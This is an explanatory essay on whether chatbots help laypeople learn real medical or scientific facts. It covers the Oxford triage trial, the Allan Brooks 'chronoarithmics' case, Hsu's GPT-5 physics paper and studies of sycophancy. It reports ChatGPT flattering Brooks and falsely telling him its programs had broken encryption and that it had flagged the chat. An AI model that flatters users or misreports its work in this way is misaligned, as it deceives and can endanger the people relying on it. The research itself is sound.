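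The researchers randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group provided 600 answers, in which participants chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named all the conditions they considered relevant. Naming one relevant condition was enough for a correct answer.

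When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. They did significantly worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher, though the paper's abstract describes them as no better than the control group. If participants using the models were correct in a third of cases, for example, the control group would have been correct in about 47 percent.

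The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care. Participants chose correctly 43 percent of the time overall, compared with 56.3 percent for the models alone.

The control group used ordinary sources, so the trial directly measured whether language models helped people more than those sources did. Participants who used the models were worse at naming conditions than the control group. Even so, Bean and colleagues found that people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

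### Where the names were lost

| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| In the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69 percent of the conversations, 26 percentage points less often than when the models had the full scenario. Participants' answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the conversations did.

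To find out why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned any more symptoms. One participant given the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones.

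Two participants with the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other that this might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark, quiet room, advice that could kill someone with bleeding on the brain. In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, one of the researchers, says nobody knows why such subtle differences changed the answer so much. The word "suddenly" plausibly explains it, because sudden onset is a main reason doctors suspect a bleed. But GPT-4o should have given an urgent warning even without that word, since the other three symptoms can also be signs of meningitis.

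The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. In two conversations, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a single unimportant term, such as "Saudi Arabia". Some participants narrowed the conversation by asking questions such as "Could this be related to stress?"

When the models named the right condition, they usually named wrong ones too. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were correct, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others did better, including one who noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone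 and steered it to the right conclusion.

According to Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, participants did not always notice or remember the relevant diagnosis when they wrote their final answers. Some may have understood the advice and not written down the condition's name, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the model users were also no better than the control group at choosing what care to seek.

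Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, compares the result to a drug that works in a test tube but not in people. She writes that chatbots reach the right diagnosis in only 35 percent of cases when they interact with real people, but that figure is for the participants' answers. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition about twice as often.

### Invented symptoms and older models

The participants were not ill. Someone with a real headache would probably try harder, and could answer follow-up questions about details the scenario left out. But the participants were given their symptoms in clear writing, while patients have to notice their own symptoms and describe them, sometimes while frightened or in pain. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

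The age of the models is a more obvious limitation. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and the paper appeared in February 2026. *KlinikeBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle clinical cases, gives some idea of the progress since. GPT-4o reached the right diagnosis in 66.4 percent of its cases, compared with 87.4 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 90.7 percent for Claude Opus 5.

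Better medical knowledge would not have helped much in the Oxford scenarios, because GPT-4o already named a relevant condition in 94.7 percent of them. To improve the results, newer models would have to be better at getting information from people and at explaining which suggestion matters. *KlinikeBench* also measures what share of the necessary questions a model asks, and newer models do not always ask more. GPT-4o asked 79.5 percent and Claude Opus 5 asked 89.9 percent, but GPT-5.4, which is newer than GPT-4o, asked only 73.5 percent.

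Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with current models, and simulated participants would not be a reliable substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, but they did well on different scenarios from the ones real people did well on.

### Models that ask questions first

The research published since then is more encouraging about what models can learn from patients than about what patients learn from models.

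*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google study in which 13,917 Fitbit app users discussed their own symptoms with one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four were designed to draw out more information before giving a final list of possible conditions. The researchers counted a chatbot as accurate if its first five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant later reported receiving from a health professional. Accuracy was about 28 percent higher on average for the four versions that drew out more information, and each was significantly more accurate than the user-led version.

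In 517 of these cases, the chatbot's suggestions were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversation. But the doctors could not ask their own questions, so this does not show that the chatbot was better at the whole task of interviewing and diagnosing a patient.

Unlike the Oxford trial, this study had real patients. Its chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, already an old model by 2026. The study measured whether the chatbot's list included the right condition, but not whether the user recognised it. In the Oxford trial, more of the loss came after the model had mentioned the condition. Participants in this study also saw the list before they reported their diagnosis, which may have influenced what some told their doctors or remembered afterwards.

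Newer models do not necessarily ask questions before giving advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in July 2026 with four scripted patients whose first messages were vague. One patient wrote "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and only later mentioned insulin-treated diabetes, a skipped dose and abnormal breathing. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. In their first replies, all three models gave home-care advice and listed warning signs for food poisoning or dehydration, and none asked about long-term illness or regular medication.

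Across the four patients, the models gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any question in nine of 12 conversations. The exception was a patient who wrote "chest hurt", which prompted all three models to give emergency warnings and ask questions. When the researchers instructed the models to ask first about whatever was most likely to change the urgency, none of the 12 conversations began with self-care advice. Even then, only one model immediately asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication. This is a small demonstration with scripted patients, but it shows how a patient's framing can mislead a model. When the vomiting patient guessed food poisoning, the models gave advice based on that guess.

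Other people's framing can have the same effect. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested an OpenAI health product on 60 written cases. Hua and colleagues report that in borderline cases its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when friends or relatives played down the symptoms. Ranji, in *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage*, reports that the product also recommended care within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of the test contributed to such failures. Neither study involved patients, so neither shows what a person would have learned from the conversation.

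Two other studies are less informative about this than they may seem:

- In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a chatbot designed to seek context asked clarifying questions in 87.7 percent of its first replies, compared with 8 percent for an ordinary one. Users found it more helpful, but the Oxford participants who used GPT-4o were also well disposed towards language models after doing worse than the control group.
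- Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes a study in The Lancet of 98 patients at a Boston clinic who talked to a chatbot before an appointment. Its suggestions matched the confirmed diagnosis in more than half of cases. Their doctors received the transcripts beforehand, though, so the chatbot's list may have influenced the diagnosis.

Language models can greatly help users with medical training. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 medical students to work on cases with or without a language model. Students with the model listed the right diagnosis first 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.4 percent for those without it. For granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3 percent and zero.

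This is probably because students know which findings matter and can tell whether a suggested disease explains them. The Oxford participants often had to choose between disease names that meant little to them. So the gap seems to depend on the user as well as the model, and there is still no good evidence that it has closed for people without medical training.

### A condition that doctors had missed

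Phoebe Tesoriere, a 23-year-old from Cardiff, had been misdiagnosed for four years when she entered her symptoms into ChatGPT. mHealth Spot's *Woman diagnosed with rare condition using ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT suggested several conditions, including hereditary spastic paraplegia, an inherited disorder that makes the legs stiff and weak. She thought "surely it can't be that" and was unsure whether to see a doctor. Her GP considered it plausible and ordered a genetic test, which confirmed the diagnosis, as OECD's *ChatGPT Aids in Correct Diagnosis of Rare Disease* (2026) also records. There is no cure, but physiotherapy can help manage the symptoms.

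This is a strong individual case because the genetic test confirmed the suggestion and, after four years of wrong diagnoses, she probably would not have found the answer soon without it.

Tesoriere's case is also compatible with the Oxford results. The trial used common conditions, and Bean and colleagues note that the results might differ for rare ones, where search engines and family doctors are probably less helpful. Unlike the participants, Tesoriere also had a doctor and a laboratory to establish which of the several names ChatGPT gave her was right.

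### Why success stories cannot give a rate

Stories like hers are now common, and WYSU's *ChatGPT saved my life* (2026) notes that they are appearing more often. In 2023, The Decoder's *ChatGPT accurately diagnoses child's chronic pain after 17 doctors fail* described a mother who learned from ChatGPT that her son might have tethered cord syndrome, in which the surrounding tissue holds the spinal cord in place. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis.

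We can't calculate a success rate from the successes without knowing the number of misses, as with the questions predicted for Katyal's tariff argument. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults, or roughly 40 million people, uses a chatbot for health information at least monthly. If only one in a million of them had a story like Tesoriere's each month, there would still be about 480 such stories a year.

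Nobody counts chatbots' wrong suggestions. People whose tests come back negative have little reason to contact a newspaper, and people who were wrongly reassured may not know there is anything to report. Companies also choose which stories to publish. In OpenAI's *When answers ran out, she asked ChatGPT*, Lauren Bannon credits the chatbot with saving her life. ChatGPT suggested Hashimoto's disease, in which the immune system attacks the thyroid, and tests then found thyroid cancer. The suggestion led to the right gland but would count as wrong in a study that scored only the name of the disease.

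Estimating a rate requires enrolling people before anyone knows how their cases will turn out, recording every suggestion, and finding out what was wrong with each person. Breda and colleagues came closest, but only 1,228 of their 13,917 participants had a usable diagnosis to compare with the chatbot's list, so nobody knows whether the list was right for the other 12,689.

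## Two discoveries that did not hold up as they first seemed

A genetic test showed Phoebe Tesoriere whether ChatGPT's suggestion was right. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from outside Toronto who had not finished high school, relied on ChatGPT itself to check its ideas. In May 2025, his chats with ChatGPT convinced him that he had founded a new kind of mathematics. Later that year, the physicist Stephen Hsu published a paper based on an idea from GPT-5, which he was much better placed to judge. He had worked on the subject for over a decade, he used other models to check the work, and the paper passed peer review. Other physicists then objected that the paper's central test does not support his conclusion.

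### From pi to a new mathematics

The New York Times obtained Brooks's whole chat history, and its investigation is available in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*. After his eight-year-old son asked him to watch a video about memorising 300 digits of pi, Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi simply. The conversation turned to physics. Brooks remarked that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript, considers this the point where ChatGPT went from fairly accurate answers to flattery.

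The conversation took 300 hours over 21 days. Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. Eight hours after the question about pi, he asked whether he sounded delusional. ChatGPT answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had "reshaped everything", including Leonardo da Vinci.

Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time. If it would have done so whether or not the theory was sound, its repeated reassurance was not evidence for the theory.

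Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the transcript with Brooks's permission. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that in a sample of 200 messages, over 85 percent of ChatGPT's replies showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and over 90 percent affirmed that he was unique.

### Real terms with loose meanings

The theory's main idea was that numbers can "emerge" over time to reflect changing values, rather than being static. The newspaper showed the material to the mathematician Terence Tao, who said it was "blurring precise technical math terminology with more informal interpretations of the same words".

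The idea about numbers can be read in two ways. The first is that quantities such as prices change over time, which is true, and mathematicians have long handled this by writing a price as a function of time. The second is that the number 7 itself changes, which has no clear meaning. A reader can agree with the first and then accept conclusions that need the second. The whole also seems more credible to someone who looks up the individual words and finds that they are real.

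The theory's name also made it harder to check. According to Futurism, Brooks's first choice, "temporal math", was too close to temporal logic, an existing field that studies statements whose truth can change over time. So he and ChatGPT settled on "chronoarithmics". Anyone who searched for the new word would find no earlier work, and could easily take that as a sign of originality. GPT-5, by contrast, had helped Zhivotovskiy by replacing his private term with one that other researchers used.

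Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT wrote programs meant to break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. The programs were real at first, but when they made little progress, ChatGPT falsely reported that they had succeeded. Brooks could not tell from the code that this was false. Tao said that such material looks rigorous because chatbots' replies are polished and often set out in numbered lists.

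Even without understanding the programs, Brooks could have tested them by asking a friend to encrypt a short message with standard software and keep the key. If the programs worked, he could have read the message back to the friend.

At ChatGPT's urging, Brooks instead sent warnings to security professionals and government agencies, including the US National Security Agency. Only a mathematician at a US federal agency replied, asking for proof. ChatGPT told Brooks that the others had not responded because his findings were so serious. With that explanation, neither an answer nor silence could count against the theory. His best friend, Louis, was no help either, since he had replied "You might be onto something!" to one of the first screenshots and was soon caught up in the plans.

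### How a second model helped end it

Near the end, Brooks asked ChatGPT whether the discoveries might be a hallucination, and it replied that "the work is sound". He then described them to Google's Gemini, which he used at work. Gemini put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He took this answer back to ChatGPT, which said after a long exchange that the discoveries were not real. Adler found that even then ChatGPT repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI, as Fortune (2025) reports.

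The New York Times gave excerpts from the conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 and had each write the next reply. At whatever point they joined the conversation, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. The test was small, with fewer than 20 earlier messages each time, but it suggests that Gemini had done better before because it was starting fresh, not simply because it was a better model. Brooks had accepted the claims one at a time over three weeks, while Gemini had received them all at once.

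Brooks had no history of mental illness. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features, but his own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. He told Michigan Public (2026) that he had suicidal thoughts when he learned the truth. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that he is now suing OpenAI.

Michigan Public also interviewed James, who believed he had to rescue his chatbot until he read the newspaper's article about Brooks. A few paragraphs in, he thought, "Oh my God, this is what happened to me". The article worked rather like a swap control by showing him that his seemingly unique experience also fitted a stranger.

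### The idea that Hsu credits to GPT-5

Standard quantum mechanics is *linear*, meaning that the rule for how a system changes does not depend on the system's state. In the late 1980s Steven Weinberg explored *nonlinear* versions, in which the rule does. In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Hsu (2025) asks whether such theories can be compatible with relativity.

The idea came up while Hsu, a professor at Michigan State University, was testing how well models understood his 2014 paper on this subject. In his companion article, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, he writes that GPT-5 summarised the paper perfectly and then proposed a new line of research, using a formulation of quantum theory by Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri notes in *AI's First Physics Paper* that Hsu had given the model a "pretty big pointer" by telling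 it to look at the quantum state of the whole field. Kajuri still found the model's approach clever and novel.

The formulation starts from the fact that relativity has no universal present. If two events are too far apart for light to get from one to the other in time, observers moving differently can disagree about which happened first. Physicists can therefore slice spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and their predictions must not depend on how they slice it. The Tomonaga–Schwinger condition checks this as follows:

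1. Take one slice and the quantum state on it.
2. Move the slice slightly forward in time at a place x, and calculate the new state.
3. Do the same at a distant place y.
4. Go back to the start and do y first, then x.

Both orders must give the same final state. In symbols, U_x U_y Ψ = U_y U_x Ψ, where Ψ is the starting state and U_x and U_y are the two small steps.

In a linear theory, this works if the operations at x and y *commute*, meaning that their order makes no difference. A nonlinear theory must satisfy a further condition because its rule at x depends on the state. The step at y changes the state, so it might also change what happens at x. Hsu derived an equation that includes these extra changes and applied it to three kinds of nonlinear theory.

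| What the rule at x depends on | Result of Hsu's calculation |
|---|---|
| The average value of a field at x itself, as in Weinberg's proposal | Passes, provided that operations at distant places commute |
| Average values at other places too | Fails |
| Average values in the past of x, as in a model by Kaplan and Rajendran | Fails |

Hsu did not accept the first result as a real pass. He argued that operations that commute at the start do not necessarily keep commuting under nonlinear rules, and concluded that nonlinear theories generally violate the condition.

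### The objection that the test measures something else

Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, at first thought the paper was correct but unnecessary. He wrote in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) that Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had answered the question 35 years earlier. After reading the paper more closely, he updated the post to report a worse problem.

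Oppenheim (2025) shows the problem in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* by applying the condition to linear theories as well. He calls a theory *local* if the rule at each place involves only that place.

| | Linear theory | Nonlinear theory |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Passes | Passes, if distant operations commute |
| Nonlocal | Fails | Fails |

The result depends on whether the theory is local, not whether it is linear. Hsu's second and third theories failed because their rules involve other places or times.

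Gisin and Polchinski's result involves *entanglement*, in which two particles share a single state. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one particle of a pair whose spins always turn out opposite, and the rule for Bob's particle depends on its average spin. Before anyone measures, up and down are equally likely, so the average is zero and the nonlinear part of the rule has no effect. If Alice measures her particle and finds it up, Bob's is now down, its average is −1, and the nonlinear part takes effect immediately, however far away he is. Gisin and Polchinski showed that such theories would allow signals faster than light. The Tomonaga–Schwinger condition cannot detect this because it compares the order of small steps in time and leaves out measurements like Alice's.

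Hsu's conclusion might still have held if his argument had shown that distant operations stop commuting. Kajuri thought it showed only that they *need not* commute. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, went further and proved that they do commute in a local nonlinear theory of this kind. Diósi (2026), in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics*, gives the general reason. For any particular starting state, the averages that enter the rule change over time in a definite way. The rule then behaves like an ordinary one that varies with time, which keeps commuting operations commuting.

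The critics Oppenheim and Diósi both conclude that Hsu's condition cannot rule out local nonlinear theories, but they disagree on some points. Oppenheim says these theories violate relativity because they allow faster-than-light signals. Diósi agrees that they break causality once someone makes a measurement, but holds that they still satisfy relativity's requirement about slicing. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) also describes Hsu's argument as rebutted, and applies his condition to a local nonlinear theory, which satisfies it.

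### Hsu's reply, and what is left of the paper

Hsu replied in a comment under Oppenheim's post that Kaplan and Rajendran believe their model escapes the Gisin–Polchinski result, but that it fails his own condition. He wrote that perhaps the new conditions "are more powerful than you think". He added that physicists still propose nonlinear theories and that results ruling out a whole class of them are notoriously hard to prove.

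This is a reasonable defence of part of the paper. Kajuri thinks the result about Kaplan and Rajendran's model may be the paper's most important, because they designed the model to respect causality and its flaw is not obvious. Oppenheim is unconvinced, since he thinks the Gisin–Polchinski argument already applies to the model and that its supposed loophole lies outside the scope of Hsu's methods. GPT-5 may not deserve the credit for this part, because peer review seems to have prompted it. The notes to *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, an episode of Hsu's podcast Manifold, describe the model as a "referee-driven test case".

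Kajuri also raised a late-1990s result by Torre and Varadarajan, which he takes to mean that the Tomonaga–Schwinger equation is not well defined in more than two dimensions. GPT-5 had not connected the result with the problem, although more than 100 papers cite it. Hsu answered that the result concerns moving a slice a long way, whereas his condition concerns tiny steps.

The condition is a real requirement and excludes some theories, so the mathematician Peter Woit goes too far in *Theoretical Physics Slop* when he calls the paper nonsense. But the paper's general conclusion about nonlinear theories does not follow from the condition, and Diósi's proof shows that the conclusion is wrong for local nonlinear theories.

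Oppenheim praises Hsu for being open about GPT-5's role, but that disclosure is in the companion article. The physics paper's acknowledgements say that AI models were used "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work", so someone who read only that paper would not learn where its main idea came from.

### Checks for a supposed breakthrough

Excitement does not show whether an idea is good. The physicist Andrew Strominger also found it exhilarating to work with ChatGPT on a problem about gluons. He told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that it felt like working with a creative person, but added that this was "all psychological".

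A writer who goes by eggsyntax published a guide on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real*, for people who think a model has helped them to a discovery. It lists warning signs, such as a long conversation, new terminology, praise for the user, no earlier publications in the field and experts who do not reply. Brooks's case had all of these. Hsu had published on his subject before, so the list would not have alarmed him much. The guide then recommends three steps:

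1. Show a summary to a leading model that has not seen the conversation, with memory turned off. Ask whether the work is valid and new without saying that it is yours, and decide beforehand how much weight to give the answer. Do not take criticism back to the first model, which may explain it away.
2. Turn the idea into a specific prediction, record it publicly, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong.
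3. Write the shortest and clearest account possible, and ask experts for feedback.

The table also includes testing the method on cases with known answers, a check that suits theoretical work better than an experiment does.

| Check | Brooks's mathematics | Hsu's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a fresh model | Caught it when he tried Gemini | Three leading models missed the main error |
| Run an experiment that could fail | Would have caught it, using a friend's encrypted message | No obvious experiment |
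| Try cases with known answers | The same encrypted message would do | Would have caught it, using a linear but nonlocal theory |
| Ask experts | One replied and asked for proof | The journal's reviewers missed it, but Oppenheim found it within days of Hsu's announcement |

Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the paper, and none of them identified the error until he pointed it out. Gemini first called the paper a breakthrough, then reversed its assessment when he mentioned the earlier work. GPT-5.1 did note that the paper added nothing new. After he explained his objection, it told him that he had found "the crux of the issue", but this is weak support for the objection because models tend to agree with their users. Newer models may do better, but testing them on this paper would not settle the question because they may have read the published criticism.

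Hsu had used a version of the first check, in which one model proposes a step and a separate one checks it, and he says this greatly reduces errors. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, he also warns that even experts can miss a model's mistakes. Checking a derivation step by step can confirm that each equation follows from the last without revealing that the result answers a different question. Similarly, most of Aletheia's technically correct answers to the Erdős problems did not address what Erdős meant.

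The paper contains half of the check on known cases. Physicists had known for decades that Weinberg's theory conflicts with relativity, yet it satisfied Hsu's condition. Hsu looked for a reason why the theory did not really pass, when he could have taken the result as a sign that the condition misses what is wrong with such theories. If he had decided in advance what a pass would mean, as the guide recommends for experiments, the result would have been harder to explain away.

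A fresh model can also wrongly reject a correct discovery. Gemini's assessment seems to have rested mainly on how unlikely Brooks's story sounded, and the same standard might have led it to reject the correct proof that Liam Price, an amateur, got from GPT-5.4 Pro. The assessment gave Brooks a good reason to look for a decisive test, but it did not settle whether he was right.

In the comments, Charlie Steiner objects to the guide's second step because plenty of good science involves no hypothesis or experiment, and would rather ask whether people know the current state of the field they claim to have advanced. The author largely agrees and concedes that the step does not quite apply to pure mathematics, but worries that people who have been fooled would use any exception to excuse themselves. Brooks, for example, could have called his theory pure mathematics, even though his claim to have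 broken encryption was testable.

Steiner's question would have stopped Brooks but not Hsu, who knew the field well and cited both Gisin and Polchinski. A more useful question for an expert is what the new method detects that the old one does not, and for the local theories it detected nothing more.

Asking experts works best when they can check the claim quickly. Other users corrected the supposed first solution to Problem 333 within hours because it was a definite claim about a numbered problem. Brooks sent warnings about a threat to global security, which gave their recipients nothing to check. The mathematician who asked him for proof was offering the test he needed, because other people can run a program that is supposed to break encryption on their own computers and see whether it works.

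## How to tell real uplift from a flattering match

Allan Brooks and Stephen Hsu each had one supposed discovery to check. To measure how often people learn something real from a model, researchers would have to check many suggestions, including the dull and mistaken ones that nobody writes about, using rules set in advance. No published study seems to do all of this, but researchers have tried most of the parts separately, and their results show how large the errors can be.

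### Two formulas and six steps

Informational uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

uplift = P(new apt concept with the model) − P(new apt concept with the best alternative)

"New" here means unfamiliar to the person. Each probability is the share of a group who end up with at least one such concept.

A second formula measures how much of the felt fit depends on the person's own case:

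specificity = mean fit rating of one's own suggestion − mean fit rating of a swapped one

The swapped suggestion is one the model wrote for someone else. Forer's students all received the same description, so its specificity was zero no matter how highly they rated it.

Six steps supply the numbers:

1. Before the exchange, test what each person already knows, with some invented terms mixed in.
2. Record every suggestion the model makes.
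3. Ask experts who do not know the source of a suggestion to judge whether it is true and apt.
4. Have each person rate their own suggestion and a swapped one, without telling them which is which.
5. Randomly assign some people to use a search engine or a human adviser instead, and apply the same tests to what they find.
6. Some weeks later, test whether each person can use the concept.

In a hypothetical study, researchers recruit 400 people, each with a problem of their own, and randomly assign 200 to use a model and 200 to use a search engine.

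| Who the researchers count | People | Share of their group |
|---|---|---|
| Model users who report a new apt concept | 120 | 60% |
| Those among them who had not known it before | 90 | 45% |
| Those among the 90 whose concept the judges accept | 50 | 25% |
| Search users whose concept passes the same tests | 20 | 10% |

A survey of the model users would give a success rate of 60 percent, but the measured uplift is 25 − 10, or 15 percentage points.

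Even that figure is uncertain. With groups of 200, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 22 points. With the same percentages and only 20 people per group, it would run from about −8 to 38, so the study could not show that the model helped.

### Finding out what people already knew

*When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* describes experiments by the psychologists Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning on people claiming to know things that do not exist. Those who believed they knew a lot about personal finance were more likely to claim knowledge of invented financial concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. In a later article, summarised in the journal newsletter OBHDP (2024), the same psychologists propose that real expertise reduces such claims, so the main concern would be people who only feel expert.

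*Bible Overclaiming and Intimate Partner Violence* shows how to score such a test. Its questionnaire lists 36 biblical characters and events, some real (Cain and Abel) and some invented ("The Journey of Aruk"). The score, d′, measures how well a person tells the two apart. The usual formula is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real items the person claims to know, F is the share of invented ones, and z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

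Suppose Ann claims to know 80 percent of the real terms and 20 percent of the invented ones. Her d′ is 0.84 + 0.84, or 1.68. Ben claims 95 percent and 60 percent, so his d′ is 1.64 − 0.25, or 1.39. Ben claims to know more terms than Ann, but he is worse at distinguishing real terms from invented ones.

Uplift looks too small when users wrongly believe they already knew a concept. The invented example excluded 30 model users from the count because they supposedly already knew the concept, but some of them may only have thought they did. Asking for a definition or an example would settle many of these cases. Invented terms also don't catch every kind of misplaced confidence, since *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* found only a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence.

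Another problem is that a list of terms can teach people the word they lacked. This would shrink the model's advantage by helping the search group most, since a search engine works much better once the user has the right word. Researchers could give the list to a random half of each group and see whether the uplift differs. Participants should also describe their problem in their own words first, because nobody can predict every term that a model will suggest.

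### Keeping the misses

Suppose the log shows that the model gave each of the 200 people five suggestions, and the judges accepted one suggestion for each of 50 people. That is a success rate of 50 in 1,000, or one in 20. This may be fine for a mathematician who can dismiss a bad lead in a minute, but it would be poor for a biologist who needs months to test each one.

The log should also include the model's answer from before the user expressed an opinion. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) studied 266 people, some of whom debated a controversial topic with a chatbot while others just read a statement. People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position moved substantially towards the user's, and moved further when it had personal information about the user. If a model agrees with someone after a long conversation, its answer partly reflects their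 own opinion.

### Why users' ratings are not enough

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. The endorsing model agreed with users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

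People who talked to the endorsing model judged themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" and were about 10 percent less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Across the three experiments, participants rated endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality and often described the endorsing models as "objective" or "fair".

In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI system. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI system, but its endorsement affected their judgement just as much.

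The main weakness is that the other model disapproved of what the user had done, so the higher ratings might reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for praise. Cheng and colleagues lacked a neutral comparison, partly because people often took "neutral" replies as mild endorsement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) adds a model that presents several perspectives without taking sides and, in two of its studies, one that challenges the user. All the models had the same instructions about tone, so this design is better for separating the effects of praise and criticism.

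*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared how often four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini still gave the right answer after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. Separately, 200 people discussed policy questions with one of the versions and rated it out of 5.

| Version | Correct after pressure | What users thought |
|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 81.9% | Least respectful and least satisfying |
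| No special instructions | 59.6% | Highest average satisfaction, 4.41 |
| Told to be mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |
| Told to be strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the ordinary version |

A developer could not have used satisfaction ratings to tell which of the last three versions to trust. But the accuracy test and the discussions were different tasks, so this does not show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. The instructions may also have made the accurate version sound colder. In a second study, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

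Users may not notice that a model is flattering them. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to fix two faulty programs. Each student used one chatbot that went along with their mistaken beliefs and another that corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, students did worse on the task and corrected fewer of their misconceptions, as measured by quizzes before and after each task. Yet they rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71 percent noticed no difference. The sample is small, but every student used both chatbots, so differences between students matter less.

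*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) may help explain why people miss a flattering match. Users tend to like a model that sounds excited about their ideas but not one that fawns, so a model can probably please them without seeming to fawn.

### Confidence without discovery

An experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) suggests that a model can mislead people without praising them. The 557 participants had to discover a rule about three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, guessed the rule and said how confident they were. A version of GPT-5.1 then supplied the next set.

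Suppose someone guesses "even numbers that go up by 2" and the model offers 8-10-12. If the model had picked even numbers at random, this would be strong evidence for the guess. If, say, one in 100 random sets of even numbers goes up by 2, seeing one makes the guess 100 times more likely relative to the true rule. But if the model chose the set because it matched the guess, the match was certain whichever rule was true, so seeing it should not change the odds. Even a perfectly rational person will become much too confident if they don't know how the model chose the set.

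| How the model chose the next numbers | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Numbers that contradicted the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Its own choice, with instructions to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| Numbers that fitted the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Its own choice, with no special instructions | 5.9% |

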